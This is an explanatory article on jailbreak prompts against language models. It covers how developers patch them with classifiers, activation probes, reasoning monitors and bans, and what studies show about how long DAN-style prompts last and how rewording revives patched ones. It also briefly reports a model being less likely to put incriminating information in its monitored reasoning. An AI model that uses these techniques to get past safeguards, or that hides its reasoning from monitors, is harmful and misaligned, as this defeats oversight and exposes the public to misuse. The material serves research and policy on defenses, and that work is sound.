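# Patched and persistent jailbreak prompts, and what jailbreaking costs in tokens and effort

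## What a jailbreak prompt is and what it means to patch one

A jailbreak prompt is text that gets an AI model to do something its developer trained it not to do or uses filters to block. The term comes from mobile phones, where jailbreaking a device means removing the manufacturer's restrictions. Here it applies to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Developers forbid some uses of these models, such as help with weapons, malware and fraud, and enforce these bans with safeguards. Safeguards are all the layers that prevent misuse: training that teaches the model to refuse, separate programs that screen inputs and outputs, and the monitoring and banning of accounts. Patching a jailbreak means changing any of these layers to stop it once the developer knows about it.

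The harm from a successful jailbreak depends on what the model can do and what systems it can reach. Kumari notes in *Explained*, a newspaper primer from November 2026, that a successful jailbreak does not mean that anybody has hacked a company or stolen its data.

### Why a trained refusal can give way

A model acquires its abilities and its refusals at different stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Instruction training then rewards it for doing what users ask, and safety training teaches it to refuse some of those requests. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, point out that web text includes instructions for crimes, and that safety measures suppress this knowledge without removing it. A jailbreak therefore only has to draw out knowledge the model already has.

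Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations of why jailbreak prompts work. The first is competing objectives. Training pushes a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing a very improbable continuation. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form that safety training never covered and answer it like any other request.

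Wei and colleagues used the two ideas to design new attacks, which they tested on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models in spring 2023. The test requests included 32 from the developers' own red-teaming (attacks that testers stage to find weaknesses) and 317 more that both models refused when asked plainly. The new attacks succeeded on over 96 percent of the requests, including all 32 from red-teaming, which earlier safety work had specifically addressed. In one check, they reversed the instructions inside a working attack, and GPT-4 no longer gave forbidden help on any request in the set. So the attack depended on the content of its instructions, and clutter alone would not have worked.

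This is decent evidence but not a full theory. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two-cause account a prominent hypothesis and describes the specific reasons for failure as still poorly understood. Researchers keep returning to the account. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the same two causes and adds that safety training on limited data tends to overfit to the attack patterns in that data.

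Wei and colleagues also predicted that larger models would not solve the problem, because the conflict is in the training goals and a more capable model has more abilities for safety training to miss. Two years later, Davies (2025) reported consistent results in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models. In a public attack competition, more capable models resisted only slightly better. The large improvements had come from companies that put deliberate effort into safeguards.

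### The "Do Anything Now" prompts

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and the best-known jailbreaks of its first year were the "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts. The user pasted in several paragraphs that told ChatGPT to play a character called DAN and repeatedly said that DAN did not have to obey OpenAI's rules. The user then asked DAN a question that ChatGPT would have refused. Wei and colleagues interpret this as a case of competing objectives, because the prompt contained so many instructions about playing the part that following them conflicted with refusing.

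*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces how such prompts spread, using 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. The first DAN prompt in the collection appeared on a Reddit forum on January 8, 2023, and within about a month variants had reached other forums and Discord. Most of the people involved were amateurs, and 632 of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once.

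The prompts also got longer. The plain DAN family averaged 426 tokens, while a later family that added more tactics to it averaged 934. The plain family stopped circulating in October 2023. Shen and colleagues tentatively attribute this to continued patching, although some effective prompts had stayed online for months.

DAN illustrates the difference between a prompt and a technique. The technique is the general idea, here a fictional role whose rules replace the developer's, and a prompt is one exact wording of it. When Shen and colleagues grouped their collection by similarity of wording, "DAN" was among the most characteristic words in four of the 11 largest groups. A developer who blocks one of those texts has patched a prompt, but not necessarily the technique.

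### One request through a hosted service

In early 2023, a jailbreak mostly had to overcome the model's own training. Now it also has to get past several more layers of defense if the target is a leading hosted model, meaning one that runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers. Suppose a user wraps a question about chemical weapons in a jailbreak prompt and sends it.

Before the model answers, a prompt may pass through a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that sorts text into what to allow and what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's version, which has one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Its developers write rules for what content is permitted and forbidden, generate artificial examples from those rules, and train both classifiers on the examples. NeuralTrust, a security vendor that summarized the documentation for OpenAI's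 GPT-5.6 model family (July 2026), reports that a fast classifier flags conversations that touch on biology or hacking, and a slower model then reasons about the flagged ones.

If the prompt passes, the model may still refuse because of its safety training. If it starts to comply, further checks can run while it writes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce each token, and can intervene before it finishes an unsafe answer. Anthropic's researchers have tested a version that takes little compute, a simple mathematical function called a linear probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a probe and an outside classifier make more independent errors than two outside classifiers do. That is a good reason to use both, since a prompt that gets past one is less likely to get past the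 other.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read that text. OpenAI monitors the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model in September 2026, but chiefly to catch the model taking unauthorized actions, which is a separate problem from users misusing it. This safeguard has also weakened. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than the previous model had and is less likely to put incriminating information there.

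Some output classifiers check the answer as it streams out and can cut it off partway, while others wait for the whole answer and can replace it with a refusal. On Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a blocked user gets a notice and an answer from a less capable model.

The last layer operates beyond a single conversation. OpenAI looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that it judges to be higher risk. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic explains that it needs the records to study jailbreaks and shut down successful attacks, and it accepts that the policy hurts its relationships with customers.

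A developer can make a patch at any of these points, but the work differs from one to another. Classifiers sit outside the model, so the developer can retrain or replace them without changing the model itself. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and by the end of the month Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block it. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99 percent of cases. The new classifier also increased over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests, because it flags more ordinary coding and debugging. A developer can also loosen a classifier, and Anthropic has since adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier so that it blocks fewer harmless questions.

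Patching the model's own refusals takes more training, so these fixes tend to come with an updated or new model. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in OpenAI's set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 family, refused 59 percent. A patch at the account level can simply be a ban, which stops one person but leaves the prompt working for everyone else.

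None of this helps much with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Blue41, a group at KU Leuven, observes that users who run the model on their own machines don't have to get past the provider's external filters. Only the refusals trained into the weights remain, and people who have the weights can train those away. The developer can release a safer version but can't patch the copies people have already downloaded.

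### How far a jailbreak reaches

A universal jailbreak is a single reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Davies compares it to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information over the many exchanges a real project would need. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests safeguards, counts a jailbreak as universal only if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). This threshold is a convention, and a jailbreak that works on 70 percent of requests would still be a concern.

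A narrow jailbreak works only for particular requests or in particular circumstances. Anthropic also describes an even milder kind, the minor jailbreak. As a safety margin, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and a minor jailbreak gets the model to answer some of these without producing anything dangerous.

Attacks can also be static or adaptive. A static attack sends fixed text, like a DAN prompt copied from a forum. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses the model's answers, including refusals, to decide what to try next. A model that resists static attacks can still be vulnerable to adaptive ones. FAR.AI's headline figures assume a low-effort attacker, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that, for some models, attackers with expertise in learning from what works found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

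### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which a jailbreak gets the model to actually comply. Kumari reports that when Anthropic tested its classifiers on 10,000 jailbreak prompts, they reduced the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent.

Whether 440 is a small number depends on how the successes are spread across prompts. If each prompt works on one question and fails on the next, an attacker has to start searching again every time. If most of the successes share a single method, the attacker can reuse it. An average success rate hides this difference. On GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded 68.5 percent of the time on average, but the best reached 99.8 percent, and an attacker will use the best. With no jailbreak at all, the model still answered about 41 percent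 of the same forbidden questions. Many of them asked for things like financial advice or help with lobbying, which OpenAI's policy restricted but the model often supplied. Without this baseline, a reader would credit the jailbreaks with many answers the model would have given anyway.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as compliance. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer, without grading its accuracy. Shen and colleagues required an answer to the question, not just a general description of the subject. This choice can change the measured success rate substantially. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju ran 3,312 tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and got a success rate of 22.6 percent when they scored each answer as either a success or a failure. When they gave weight to partial leaks of harmful information, the rate for the same answers was 52.7 percent.

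### Why public reports seem to disagree

"The model was jailbroken" can therefore mean that it once said something rude, or that it will reliably help with anything in a weapons domain. Some people also use the word for getting a model to reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. Anthropic does not try to prevent this and publishes its own system prompts.

Davies thinks this is much of why outsiders find the subject hard to follow. Jailbreaking looks trivial on social media and can look very hard in company papers, and both impressions can be accurate about the same model. His team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for requests about biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful material, because the developer had concentrated its effort on biology. Providers also differ widely.

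Jailbreak evaluations also differ in what they test. OpenAI runs the one in its GPT-5.6 documentation on the model alone, without the classifiers and other production safeguards. A researcher who attacks the public service faces those safeguards too, so there is no reason to expect the two scores to match.

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 after learning of a jailbreak. Anthropic replied that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, and that the reported method only got the model to do routine defensive work that weaker models would do anyway. Anthropic was not a neutral party, but a model can have a working jailbreak even if no universal one exists.

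## Four views of what patching and higher costs achieve

The dispute over Fable 5 was about how to judge a safeguard that somebody has already beaten. Nearly everyone who works on the problem accepts that a skilled and persistent attacker can jailbreak any current model. They disagree about how much that matters, and therefore about how useful a patch is. Most of their arguments fit one of four views, and several people hold more than one.

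### Cost is the protection

In a June 2026 statement, Anthropic acknowledged that it suspects no developer can currently build a model that resists every jailbreak, and that it expects people to find universal jailbreaks eventually. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a policy paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes the problem to how machine learning works. A model learns from examples to tell acceptable requests from forbidden ones. Better examples make it more accurate, but no model judges every new case correctly, so an attacker can keep looking for a forbidden request that the model treats as acceptable.

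A developer can still make attacks harder and less useful to the attacker. Anthropic aimed to make jailbreaks of Fable 5 either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to catch successful attacks through monitoring. These aims support each other. A serious cyberattack usually takes several steps, so an attacker with only narrow jailbreaks may need a new one for each. A universal jailbreak would cover every step, but a long search for one produces many failed attempts, which give the developer a chance to notice the account. If the developer catches the attack later, it can ban the account and patch the method, and the attacker has to start again.

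In an Indian Express article, Anthropic spokesperson Paruul Maheshwary said of the company's layers of protection, "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others." According to the article, monitoring exposed Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. So monitoring can catch serious attackers, though in that case only after they had used Claude. Experts in the article say monitoring is also limited because companies have to watch an enormous volume of activity and don't want to ban legitimate customers.

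This strategy also has drawbacks for the defender. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards, and it knowingly blocked more harmless requests than it had with any earlier model. It argues that the strategy makes Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already on the market, but doesn't claim that nobody can misuse it.

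### Patching only catches up

Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute has spent two years attacking leading models and helping developers fix the weaknesses it finds. Davies says his team has responded to every advance in defense with more sophisticated attacks and has jailbroken every model it tried. He thinks defenders are still "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries, and he expects such adversaries' attacks to keep getting more complex.

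Matt Fredrikson takes a similar view. He is a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University and chief executive of Gray Swan AI, a startup that helps companies secure their AI systems. In The Indian Express article, he says that guardrails will probably remain a challenge for some time and that determined people can bypass them, sometimes without much effort. His co-founder Zico Kolter also warns that attackers are becoming more sophisticated, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan's tests found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which is worrying because developers have put so much of their effort into biology.

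Part of the reasoning is that developers patch the attacks they have seen, which leaves attackers free to use any others. Italian researchers got past the safety controls of 31 AI systems by putting their requests into verse. Piercosma Bisconti, one of the researchers, thinks almost any change of style could do the same. If he is right, a developer who teaches a model to refuse harmful requests in verse has dealt with only one of a great many styles.

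Developers may also hear about a jailbreak late, or never. Some people who find one keep it to themselves so they can use it before developers patch it. Others want to report it but struggle to reach the right team. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes having to go through personal contacts at the companies, which most researchers don't have.

Sometimes a developer knows about a jailbreak and leaves it alone. The security firm LayerX told Anthropic about a simple way to get Claude to attack a computer network, and the method still worked weeks later. A patch might have stopped hackers, but it might also have stopped companies from testing their own defenses. Or Eshed, LayerX's chief executive, predicts that a large number of attacks will eventually force developers to reconsider. The example complicates the view that patching is purely a race between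 developers and attackers, since a developer may leave a jailbreak unpatched when the patch would hurt its customers too much.

Davies is more hopeful than this view might suggest. He reports "real progress", mainly because his team took hours to break a model released six months after one it had broken in minutes. "Catching up" can therefore mean either that attackers get in as easily as ever or that they still get in but have to work much harder.

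### The least protected capable model sets the threat

The first two views mostly concern a contest between one developer and its attackers. FAR.AI, which Adam Gleave co-founded and runs, looks at the whole market. If one model refuses an attacker, the attacker will probably try several others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes what follows as a race with three possible endings: the attacker settles for something less severe, attracts the attention of security staff, or finds a model weak enough to break. Overall security therefore depends heavily on the weakest group of frontier models attackers can reach.

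On this view, even a perfect patch to one developer's model barely reduces the danger to the public, because attackers can switch to another model. FAR.AI found that the cost of breaking leading models differs by more than a hundredfold. Attackers can also use open-weight models. In the Indian Express article, Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, says that stripping the guardrails from such a model was very complicated a year earlier, but people can now do it from a phone.

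The argument holds only if attackers can access the model and it is capable enough to help them. A model that knows little about chemistry doesn't help someone who wants a chemical weapon, however easy it is to jailbreak. FAR.AI therefore compares frontier models, whose abilities are close enough that an attacker might swap one for another.

Every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known class of attack, and other developers already run defenses against each class. FAR.AI has therefore published a minimum standard listing attacks that a frontier model should withstand, which developers can meet using defenses their competitors have already deployed. Governments could require models to meet this standard before public agencies buy them. If FAR.AI is right about how attackers behave, this would do more for the public than further improving the best-defended model.

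### A jailbreak matters for what it adds

Anthropic built its proposed scale for rating jailbreaks around capability gain, meaning how much further a jailbreak takes an attacker than existing tools do. If an attacker could already do the same thing with a free tool, the safeguard has failed but the attacker has gained nothing, so Anthropic stops scoring and files the finding as informational.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has proposed a similar scale. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum treats capability gain as the most important component and lets it limit the others. In the article's example, criminals already sell the service of flooding a website with traffic until it stops working, so a jailbroken model that does the same adds little. The rating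 could be higher if the model did it better than those services.

The comparison changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic also lowers the score when a jailbroken model produces many answers and only some work, since the attacker then needs the expertise to pick out the good ones.

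Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who now works at the AI security startup Corridor, applied this reasoning to Fable 5. He organized an open letter against the government's restrictions, and Fortune (2026) reported that about 100 cybersecurity professionals had signed it. He told Hendrix in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (2026) that Amazon's researchers had gotten past a protection that other models don't have. The researchers got individual flaws and some demonstration code from Fable 5, and Stamos agrees with Anthropic that other public models will supply these without a jailbreak.

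Stamos accepts that Mythos, the less restricted version of the same model, is probably the best system for finding bugs. He says it stands out because it can search an enormous codebase for hours and then write complete working attacks, and Amazon did not claim to have unlocked that ability in Fable 5. He also argues that a model can't write secure code unless it can find flaws in code, so a ban on all security work would make it worse at programming.

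This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks deserve an emergency response, but it has two weaknesses. First, the companies proposing the scales also make the models, and Anthropic was using the argument to defend its own product. Second, a score of zero means only that the jailbreak adds no danger to what already exists. If every leading model will help with an attack, each new jailbreak can score zero while the public is in serious danger. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and that developers should still handle it under their ordinary policies.

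### The US government's objection

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, rejects this way of minimizing a jailbreak. In his account of the government's position, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos share an underlying model, so Fable 5's guardrails keep ordinary customers from Mythos's hacking abilities. Sacks wrote that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious.

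This view has some merit. A report shows what one team got out of a model before the team stopped, and an attacker using the same method might get further. A government that waits for proof of a severe result may not get it until an attack happens. A company is also in an awkward position if it describes a model as exceptionally dangerous when asking for regulation, then describes a weakness in that model's safeguards as minor.

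But as a general rule, the objection would apply to every leading model, because they all have some jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. Anthropic does accept that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process with clear legal rules. Sacks's argument also depends on the jailbreak actually unlocking the cyberweapon, which Stamos and Anthropic dispute.

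CNAS takes a position between them. It regards jailbreaks as unavoidable in principle but thinks developers can make them much harder, and it wants the government's response to depend on the degree of risk. It would ask how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the unlocked material is and how many people can obtain the method. It would also ask whether the jailbreak keeps working through a long conversation or hours of autonomous work, because one that yields only a single answer may be useless for a whole attack.

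### Where the views fit together

Most of these positions are compatible. Anthropic expects attackers to keep finding jailbreaks, and Davies agrees that developers have made the work harder. The open question is whether developers can raise the cost faster than attackers can lower it. FAR.AI also treats cost as protection, since it ranks models by what they cost to break. Its finding that known defenses would fix the weak models is compatible with Davies's view, because FAR.AI tested fairly basic attacks built from publicly available components, while Davies is talking about experts who invent new ones.

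FAR.AI and the supporters of capability-gain ratings both ask what else an attacker could use. If a poorly protected model gives the same help as a well-protected one, a jailbreak of the well-protected model counts as minor on the rating scales, which is compatible with FAR.AI's view that the poorly protected model is the urgent problem.

It also follows that hard-to-break safeguards are most valuable on a model well ahead of its competitors. Attackers can't get the same help elsewhere, so they have to do the work of breaking the safeguards or give up. As other models catch up, the safeguards protect the public less, even if they are as hard to break as before.

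Sacks's position is harder to reconcile with the others. Someone who thinks a broken guardrail is serious in itself will want to patch it before knowing what the jailbreak adds, whereas someone using the rating scales has to find that out first.

### The factual questions underneath

Four questions of fact would settle much of the disagreement:

1. Do patches stop variants? If a patch blocks a whole technique, the attacker has to search again and the costs add up, as Anthropic hopes. If a small change of wording gets around it, the attacker pays for one search and then only for touch-ups. Anthropic's June patch doesn't settle this, because the success it reported was against the one technique that Amazon had found. Anthropic also concedes that ordinary software flaws are more straightforward to find and patch than jailbreaks are.

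2. Are other models real substitutes? FAR.AI's argument needs them to be, and so does Stamos's defense of Fable 5. The answer probably depends on the task. Many models can find a single bug, but far fewer can search a huge codebase and write a complete attack, and those few may not be available to the public.

3. Which attackers does the cost stop? A search that takes Davies's experts several hours might defeat an amateur and barely slow down a government. Skill matters as well as money, and Anthropic's scale separates expertise in jailbreaking from expertise in hacking because a person can have one without the other. Publication can also remove the cost for everybody else, since people who copy a working method don't have to pay for the search.

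4. Do jailbroken answers stay competent? A model can comply and still give bad instructions. If jailbreaks make models noticeably worse, success rates and break-in costs overstate the danger, and an expert gains less than the transcript suggests. FAR.AI did not measure how useful the answers would be to a real attacker. If the model keeps its full ability, Sacks has a stronger case for worrying about any method that reaches the abilities Fable 5 shares with Mythos.

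## How a jailbreak is patched, and whether the patch stops its variants

To patch a jailbreak, a developer first has to learn that it exists. The developer then confirms that it works, changes a safeguard, and checks that ordinary users can still get their work done. Companies publish little about this process. Most of the public evidence comes from researchers who imitate it in experiments, or who run the same jailbreaks against a model before and after an update.

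### From discovery to release

Developers learn about jailbreaks from their own testers, outside researchers, public forums and monitoring of their services. Forum posts are easy to collect but unreliable. Shen and colleagues found that people commenting on shared jailbreaks often discussed whether the prompt worked.

Monitoring tends to detect jailbreaks late. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) built an experimental version of the patch cycle. They assume that the developer can recognize a harmful answer only after the user has received it. A careful check may be too slow or expensive to run while the answer streams out. Under that assumption, a patch can stop only attacks that come after the first successful one.

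The developer next has to reproduce the jailbreak. A model's answers vary between tries, so a single screenshot is weak evidence. Shen and colleagues asked the model every test question five times with each prompt. The developer also has to test the jailbreak on other harmful requests, to learn whether it is narrow or universal, and on other versions of the model, since a prompt that works on one may fail on another.

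The fix depends on the jailbreak. The developer can retrain the model or a classifier, ban an account, filter out known wording with a regular expression (a pattern that a program matches against text), or have software edit each prompt before the model reads it.

Training a classifier or a model usually takes many examples, and the developer may have only one captured jailbreak prompt. Peng and colleagues solved this with a step they call jailbreak proliferation. They gave the captured prompt to a language model, which summarized the strategy and then wrote new prompts that used it to ask for other harmful things. They ran this step 1,000 times for each strategy and mixed the results with ordinary requests, so that the classifier had to learn to tell the two apart.

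The next step is to test for over-refusal by counting the harmless requests that the patched system now blocks. Without that count, a lower attack success rate means little, because a developer could stop every jailbreak by blocking every prompt. Peng and colleagues counted refusals on WildChat, a public collection of questions people have asked ChatGPT. For their best defense, they set the blocking threshold to keep the refusal rate the same as before the patch.

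*JailbreakRadar* (2024), a comparison of jailbreaks across several models, notes that companies commonly improve safety in updates without release notes, and that many older jailbreaks then stop working. Attackers learn of the change when a prompt fails, and some then modify the prompt. The developer therefore has to keep monitoring for variants and return to the first step whenever one gets through.

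### Who reports a jailbreak and who keeps it

Many-shot jailbreaking fills a very long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and it worked on models from several companies. Anthropic, whose researchers had studied the method, briefed other developers in confidence and added some mitigations to its own systems before publishing it. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the company published the method because it wanted more researchers working on a fix and wanted developers to get used to sharing such discoveries. It also thought the method was so simple that others would soon find it.

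Anthropic also reasoned that the models of 2024 did not yet pose catastrophic risks, so it was better to expose the weakness then than to wait for more dangerous models. That argument is weaker now that leading models are much more capable, and researchers tend to withhold more detail. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report on FAR.AI's tests, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) printed only shortened transcripts of successful attacks and sent the complete ones privately to the companies concerned.

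Academic researchers have an incentive to report jailbreaks because they plan to publish anyway and want to do so responsibly. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to five organizations, including OpenAI, but by the time they submitted their paper only one, the research group LMSYS, had acknowledged the report. Peng and colleagues recommend bug bounties, which pay people for reporting weaknesses and probably matter most to those who don't plan to publish.

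People who want to keep using a jailbreak have good reason to hide it. Shen and colleagues saw users on Discord, where many chat groups are invitation-only, ask others not to copy prompts to public sites because developers might notice. One family of prompts that started on Discord took 109 days to reach prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Across the large families, prompts reached these websites an average of 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord.

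People kept improving their prompts despite the secrecy. The most active account in the collection, on Discord, refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

Hoarding also skews what developers patch. Peng and colleagues point out that rapid patching works best when most people who discover jailbreaks are well-meaning and use strategies similar to those of malicious users. A developer can then learn about dangerous methods from harmless people. If serious attackers use different methods and keep them secret, the developer may patch every jailbreak it hears about and still miss the ones those attackers use.

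### How fast each kind of patch works, and whom it covers

Retraining a classifier is probably the quickest way to change what happens for every user of a hosted model. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 was ready in the same month as the report that prompted it. Retraining can also be a small job, since the guard model that Peng and colleagues retrained has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading chatbot. They didn't time a real deployment, though, and they stress that speed also depends on whether a company already has testing and release procedures in place.

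When the model itself is retrained, its new refusals apply wherever it is used, even where no classifier screens the traffic. But the change usually arrives with a new version. OpenAI's dated versions of GPT-3.5 in 2023 came from March, June and November, so a user could wait months for the next one. After the June version came out, researchers could still choose the March version through OpenAI's API, and so could anyone whose jailbreak no longer worked on the newer one.

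A new version can also behave differently on tasks unrelated to safety. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on several kinds of task. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 percent to 51 percent. The share of its code that ran exactly as written fell from 52 percent to 10 percent, mostly because the June version added formatting around the code. Without that formatting, the June version passed 70 percent of the problems, against 52 percent in March. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether safety training contributed to these changes, but they show how much a company has to retest when it replaces a model that other people's software relies on.

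Banning an account can be faster than any retraining, and the developer doesn't have to understand the jailbreak to do it. A ban also stops the user from working on variants, at least until they open another account. Bans work better against a jailbreak that only a few people know, because banning those people removes most of its users, than against a published prompt with thousands of readers, where a ban does almost nothing.

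### The ChatGPT jailbreaks of 2023

The best early evidence on how long jailbreaks last comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because several research teams ran the same prompts on successive versions. Those models are now outdated, but few later studies have compared versions as cleanly.

Chen and colleagues tested a single jailbreak, the one with the most votes on a website that collected them. It told the model to play an amoral chatbot. They combined it with 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly, and labeled every response by hand. With the jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 78 percent of the questions in March and 31 percent in June. GPT-3.5, which the same company also updated over those three months, hardly changed, going from 100 percent to 96 percent.

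GPT-4 became more cautious in general between March and June. Without any jailbreak, it answered 21 percent of the sensitive questions in March and only 5 percent in June. Its response rate on ordinary opinion polls also fell, from 97.6 percent to 22.1 percent. The GPT-4 result that Chen and colleagues measured may therefore reflect this general caution rather than a patch for that prompt, since a company could make a model refuse more of everything without ever having seen the jailbreak.

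Shen and colleagues followed many more prompts for longer. They tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups in their collection, using 390 forbidden questions, on the March, June and November versions of GPT-3.5. They also tested 129 prompts from smaller groups. The June update made almost no difference. By November, the average success rate of the well-known prompts had fallen from 67.1 percent to 10.3 percent, and more than 70 percent of those prompts worked less than a tenth of the time.

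In a smaller experiment, *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) tested known handwritten jailbreaks on the same three versions of GPT-3.5, alongside an automated method that wrote new prompts for each version. The handwritten prompts succeeded less often with each update, while the new ones succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on all three versions.

| Jailbreaks tested on GPT-3.5 | Source | March 2023 | June 2023 | November 2023 |
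|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the 11 largest groups, average | Shen and colleagues | 68.5% | 67.1% | 10.3% |
| Prompts from the 11 largest groups, best | Shen and colleagues | 99.8% | 99.7% | 47.7% |
| Prompts from smaller groups, average | Shen and colleagues | 64.4% | 61.4% | 16.2% |
| Prompts from smaller groups, best | Shen and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 86.7% |
| One popular prompt | Chen and colleagues | 100% | 96% | not tested |
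| Known handwritten prompts | *All in How You Ask for It* | 77.2% | 66.1% | 51.3% |
| Prompts written afresh for each version | *All in How You Ask for It* | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |

The November figures for known prompts were 10.3 percent in one study and 51.3 percent in the other, probably because the two teams used different prompts and questions. Shared jailbreaks vary in how long they last, but a typical popular prompt from early 2023 seems to have worked for several months and then failed quite suddenly.

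The less popular prompts did a little better in November, and three of them, including two from Discord, still succeeded more than 80 percent of the time. This sample is too small to prove that hiding a prompt protects it, but the result is what one would expect if OpenAI mostly patched the prompts it could easily find.

Users responded to patches by writing new versions. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) compared successive DAN prompts and found that the newest one succeeded in all 200 attempts, while older ones did worse. It attributed the difference to OpenAI noticing the old patterns and starting to block them. The newer prompts may also have been better written, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

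JailbreakRadar later retested known attacks every two weeks. On GPT-3.5, all of them became less effective over time except one, an adaptive attack in which a second language model keeps revising the prompt until the target complies. Results on GPT-4 were steadier, but the version tested dated from June 2023 and may not have been updated much during the test. The exception on GPT-3.5 fits the experiment with freshly written prompts, since updates make fixed prompts less effective but largely fail to stop an attacker who writes new ones for the current version.

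### What OpenAI seems to have patched

Shen and colleagues found two clues about the safeguard that appeared by November. First, the share of forbidden questions that GPT-3.5 answered without a jailbreak barely changed across the three versions, so it had not become more cautious in general, unlike GPT-4 in the other study. Second, when the researchers used prompts that no longer worked to ask for the sum of 1 and 1, the model still refused. The question can't have caused the refusal, so OpenAI had apparently added something that recognized the text around it, although the company never described such a safeguard.

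The researchers then automatically reworded the old prompts in six different ways. All six raised the average success rate, from 10.3 percent to between 27 and 39 percent. The best prompt's success rate had fallen to 47.7 percent, and rewording a tenth of the prompt brought it back to 85.7 percent. Beating an unmodified prompt's score typically took fewer than ten attempts, and fewer than four for the most effective prompts.

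The patch had a real effect, since even the reworded prompts were well below their March average. It mostly stopped people who copied and pasted, though someone willing to make a few small changes could regain much of the old performance without a new idea.

Classifiers not trained on jailbreaks did little to stop them. Shen and colleagues also tested three outside safeguards of this kind on the March version. OpenAI's moderation tool, which sorts harmful text into categories such as violence and hate, lowered the average success rate of jailbreaks by 9.1 percentage points. The other two lowered it by 3 points or less.

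### Training a patch on one captured example

Peng and colleagues asked whether a developer could do better by training on variants before attackers produced them. Public attacks had broken seemingly strong new defenses within hours of their release, so they suggested that developers concentrate on noticing new jailbreaks and reacting quickly.

They tested the idea on six jailbreak strategies. Some encode the harmful request, some spread it over several turns and some bury it in a longer task. For each strategy they prepared one set of attacks in the form the defender had seen and another set that used an unseen variant, such as a different code. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each behind a classifier that screened the prompts.

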